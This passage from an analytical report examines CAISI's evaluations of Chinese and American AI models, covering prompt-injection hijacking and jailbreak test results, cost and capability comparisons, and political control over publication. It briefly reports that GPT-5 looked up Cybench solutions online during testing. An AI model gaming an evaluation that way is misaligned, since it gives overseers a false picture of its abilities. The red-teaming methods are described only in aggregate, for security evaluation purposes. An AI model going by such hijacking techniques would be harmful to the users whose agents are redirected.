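These rankings depend on a small number of people. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and successes against Kimi and DeepSeek rose sharply when someone discovered a template that worked in many scenarios. Different contestants might well have changed the order in the middle of the table. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models came out best, but contestants saw the models under random names, so it would have been hard for anyone to favour Anthropic's. Gray Swan has an interest too, and Dziemian (2026) ends *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* by promoting the company's testing and monitoring products.

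The results also go out of date quickly. Only 16% of the repeated attacks succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, about a third of the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held further rounds by August 2026. CAISI receives the competition data and plans to use it to improve its own tests, as it explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

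The results on Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, differ more clearly from CAISI's pattern. The page lists hijacking rates from May 2026 for five models. Kimi K2.5's rate was 16.6%, lower than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (27.2%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.6%). Only Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower rate, at 10.7%. Wizwand doesn't give the number of attempts, so this is weak evidence compared with the competition, but it is still a good reason not to assume that every Kimi model is easier to hijack than every leading American one.

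### CAISI's better test, and a Chinese model that passed most of it

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. It included the first security results the US government had published for a Kimi model. CAISI had also improved its methods, which addressed several objections to its 2025 work.

The hijacking test combined each of four malicious tasks with each of three places to plant them, making 12 combinations. For each model and combination, CAISI chose the most effective of its 31 public attacks using scenarios reserved for that purpose, then measured that attack on new scenarios.

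None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran its program for finding new attacks five times, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. Its resistance therefore can't be explained only by Z.ai training it against published attacks. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, likely hedging because the test with new attacks covered only one malicious task and one place to plant it.

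If GLM-5.2 resisted better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 but worse than the American closed models, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still behind OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. This is more direct evidence about Kimi than anything CAISI published in 2025, although it applies to K2.6 and not to K2 Thinking.

CAISI tested 30 public jailbreaks and doesn't mention using a separate development set to choose the best one, so luck may have raised the jailbreak success rates somewhat. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests. CAISI scored the detail in each reply by the percentage of relevant keywords it contained, and the best jailbreak tended to lower GLM-5.2's detail score.

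Z.ai, like DeepSeek, releases its weights and works under Chinese regulations. GLM-5.2's results therefore show that weak resistance to public attacks is not a fixed trait of Chinese open-weight models. Earlier signs of this came from Qwen2.5's results in DeepSeek's own test and from Cisco's multi-turn study, where GLM-4.5-Air did much better than DeepSeek V3.1. Developers seem to have a good deal of control over how well their models resist these attacks.

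The biology results were much less reassuring. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, but it answered far more than the American models, and in more detail. Only the American models had filters running in CAISI's test, so, as in 2025, it is unclear how much of this gap comes from training.

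## How did geopolitics shape the reports and their reception?

Before CAISI measured anything, the Trump administration had decided to test Chinese models and count Chinese Communist Party narratives. It did not determine the scores, some of which later favoured Chinese developers. Political influence is clearest in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement about the 2025 results, which went well beyond the findings. Its effect on the choice of benchmarks is harder to judge. From mid-2026, political influence also extended to whether CAISI could publish at all.

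### What the mandate decided in advance

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued on 3 June 2025, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. CAISI would evaluate "U.S. and adversary AI systems", track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors, other security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI, which compared American models with Chinese ones, was therefore also responsible for defending American companies' interests abroad.

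Lutnick promised to keep AI secure by national-security standards and also to stop such standards from limiting innovators. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" and saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. According to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". It also repeated the June instruction to look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence. The plan therefore directly ordered CAISI to test for party narratives, leaving it free mainly to decide how to write the questions and score the answers.

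The plan did not order a matching test for the American government's talking points. To address slant in American models, it directed federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models are "free from top-down ideological bias". It also instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidelines on AI risk, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the guidelines don't specifically mention misinformation.

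CAISI asked American models the same questions about China, so its scores fairly compare how often each model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's claims. They don't measure which country's models are more politically slanted overall. If a Chinese institute wrote 190 questions about the Iraq war and American sanctions and listed Washington's talking points, it might well find that American models agreed with more of them than Chinese models did, even if both institutes scored every answer correctly. The Oversight Board's count of refusals had already shown a bias in some American models that CAISI's test wasn't designed to detect.

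CAISI can download a DeepSeek model without permission, but it tests American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Because CAISI needs these companies' cooperation, it has some reason not to embarrass them. Still, it published its finding that GPT-5 had looked up Cybench solutions online.

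### "American vs. adversary AI"

NIST opened its September 2025 announcement with a summary of the findings and then quoted Lutnick. His statement is much more sweeping than the findings.

| Lutnick's statement | CAISI's evaluation |
|---|---|
| "American vs. adversary AI" | Four models from two American companies, three from one Chinese company |
| "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" | The best American model led on almost every benchmark, by very different margins |
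| "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" | The growing use of these models "may pose a risk" |

CAISI's list of tasks already included the word "adversary", so Lutnick was using the language of the mandate. "Foreign AI" would also include models from France or South Korea, but CAISI tested none of those. The phrase "may pose a risk" comes from the technical report, as quoted by Daily Security Review.

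MeriTalk quoted Lutnick's remarks alongside two of the report's caveats. The first was that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". NIST routinely adds disclaimers to documents that name commercial products, though this one is odd in a report that found American models ahead on nearly everything. The second caveat was that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", which is more useful to a reader deciding how much weight to give the results.

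DeepSeek was "far behind" on some subjects but not others. The scores CAISI published with its Kimi evaluation put V3.1 about 34 points behind GPT-5 on Cybench, but only about one point behind the best American model on MMLU-Pro. NIST's claim that the best American model solved "over 20% more" software and cyber tasks, if anything, understated the lead in hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, the best American model scored 66.7% to DeepSeek's 54.8%, which is about 22% more tasks, but on Cybench it scored 73.5% to 40%, or about 84% more.

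Press accounts also introduced errors. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek models cost 35% more than a comparable American model, but CAISI had found that the American model cost 35% less, which means DeepSeek's cost about 54% more (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54). MeriTalk also wrongly applied the 20% gap to tasks in general.

### Reactions in Washington, and DeepSeek's own account

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" in April 2025, months before CAISI published its evaluation. The committee cited the app's transfers of data to China, the model's censorship and its alleged use of stolen American technology.

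Axios expected CAISI's report to help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Representative Darin LaHood hoped it would win more bipartisan support for a bill that would do this. But such bans mainly concern the app's data transfers. The hijacking results are more relevant to an agency that wants to run the downloaded weights itself and let an AI agent read its email.

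Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, told Axios that Chinese models were "spreading fast" and compared them to "Huawei on steroids". NIST had reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost 11 times their earlier level. R1 came out that month, so the starting point was low. The figure is good evidence of growing interest in DeepSeek, but it can't show that DeepSeek was replacing American open-weight models without a comparable figure for their growth.

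Politicians also cited CAISI's work in later political arguments. In a June 2026 letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote that its DeepSeek research helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee that November, cited NIST's judgement that a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. LaHood's comment, Budd's letter and the House report support legislation or ask for action, but none is a binding decision based on the results.

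In 2025 NIST listed cost among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but in the 2026 House report the two committees worried that Chinese developers, with state support, offered prices American companies struggled to match. The committees also found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers wanted.

DeepSeek's own publications agree with CAISI about jailbreaking but give a much more favourable account of V4 Pro's capabilities. DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement, which appeared about two weeks before CAISI's evaluation, showed that R1 was easy to jailbreak without a filter. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's 2026 data put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were then two months old, while CAISI's own tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

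### Was the cost comparison biased?

CAISI could easily have favoured American companies in its cost comparison, because the result depends heavily on which two models are compared. In 2025, it compared the cost of V3.1 with that of GPT-5-mini across 13 benchmarks. NIST describes the two as performing at a similar level, which makes the pairing sensible, since a comparison with GPT-5 would have mixed differences in price with differences in quality. But NIST's summary doesn't explain how CAISI chose GPT-5-mini from the possible models. Its heading also overstates the result by claiming, based on a single pair, that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models".

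In its May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI published its rule. It removed American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini was left. The two models were well matched. On CAISI's overall capability scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749, with 95% margins of 28 and 46 points. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is

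√(28² + 46²) ≈ 54,

so the gap of 51 points could be due to chance.

V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks in the cost comparison, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI again generalised from one pair of models, this time in DeepSeek's favour, writing that V4 was "more cost efficient than other models of similar capability". The 2025 and 2026 results don't contradict each other, because both companies had released new models at new prices.

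The token prices help explain why the result varied between benchmarks. Per million tokens, V4 cost $1.74 for new input, about $0.015 for cached input (text the provider has recently processed) and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50, respectively. The tasks in the next table are invented, and both models use the same number of tokens.

| Task | New input | Cached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
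|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard mathematics problem | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| Summarise a long document | 100,000 | 0 | 2,000 | $0.18 | $0.08 |
| Work as an agent that rereads its notes | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $0.17 | $0.20 |

A tester using accurate prices could still make either V4 or GPT-5.4 mini look cheaper by choosing the right tasks. The models also write different amounts of text, so CAISI was right to measure the total cost of each task instead of comparing price lists. However, it averaged costs only over tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failed attempts. It also excluded two benchmarks for technical reasons, but even if GPT-5.4 mini had been cheaper on both, V4 would still have been cheaper on five of the nine.

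The price gap looks far larger in comparisons that don't match models by ability. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* reports that Artificial Analysis spent about three cents running V4-Flash through its tests and $1.86, about 62 times as much, running GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 2026 finding is good evidence that CAISI doesn't simply shape its cost figures to suit the Commerce Department, but it can't show whether the 2025 pairing was the fairest available.

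### What "eight months behind" depends on

CAISI's estimate of V4's lag is more open to dispute, because it depends heavily on three of the nine benchmarks. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
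| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

On the last six tests, V4 averaged slightly higher than Opus 4.6, which fits DeepSeek's account. On the first three, it averaged almost 16 points lower. CAISI gave each of its five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, and PortBench is one of two software tests, so the first three rows carry

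1/5 + 1/5 + 1/10 = 50%

of the weight in this table. Averaged this way, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points. If each of the nine benchmarks counted equally, it would trail by 4.8. CAISI fitted a statistical model to the results instead of taking simple averages, and its wider chart drew on 16 benchmarks, so these figures only illustrate how much the weighting matters.

DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to well-known public tests, which could explain the pattern. PortBench is private, and outsiders have had little access to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used, so a developer would find it hard to prepare for either. But the hacking test's challenges come from a public training platform, so V4's low score there looks more like a real weakness, although CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks.

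CAISI stated that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and hadn't selected them based on results. If two models are equally good and luck decides which of them wins each of 16 tests, a tester who chooses afterwards can publish only the tests that model A won, probably about eight, and report that model A won every test. Committing to all 16 in advance obliges the tester to publish the losses too.

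Such a commitment can't make the original choice of benchmarks neutral, because a tester may already know where a rival is weak. By April 2026, CAISI knew that DeepSeek's largest gaps had been in software and hacking. The V4 table also omits MMLU-Pro, on which V3.1 had come within about a point of the best American model. One innocent explanation is that MMLU-Pro had become a poor way to tell models apart, since all five in CAISI's December comparison scored between 85% and 91%. Publishing a dated list of benchmarks before each evaluation would let outsiders check the commitment, though they could still dispute whether the list was fair.

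CAISI also reproduced the developer's own score for V4 on GPQA-Diamond, and later reproduced one of the developer's scores for GLM-5.2. This protects against running a rival's model incorrectly, which is the simplest way to make it look bad, deliberately or by accident. But the software and hacking tests required V4 to work as an agent in a standard program supplied by CAISI, with a limit on tokens. V4 could run correctly on GPQA-Diamond's science questions and still perform worse in that program than in one designed for it.

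Other estimates suggest that eight months was reasonable, perhaps slightly high. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that UK AISI put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) similarly found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities close to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

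The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasted the widening gap in CAISI's chart with Artificial Analysis figures showing a roughly constant gap. Some of this disagreement could come from whether the gap is measured in months or points. If the best models gain 20 points a month, an eight-month lag equals 160 points. If progress speeds up to 30 points a month, the same lag equals 240 points, so the gap is steady in months but has grown in points.

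### Control over publication

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI was among the companies that had argued for preserving CAISI's power. In April, the White House had asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he began leading CAISI. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

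Budd's letter asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. The halt was partial, since CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July. But by November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the same Associated Press story.

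Committing to benchmarks doesn't help if officials can withhold a whole evaluation. If CAISI tested ten Chinese models, half of which resisted hijacking well, and the White House released only the five bad results, every published score would be correct, but readers would conclude that Chinese models are always easy to hijack. Officials might also withhold a result showing that a Chinese model was very good at hacking. The Action Plan's instruction to publish "as appropriate" leaves room for both. Joint testing offers some protection. UK AISI also had the Kimi K3 results, so US officials could not have kept them secret without British cooperation.
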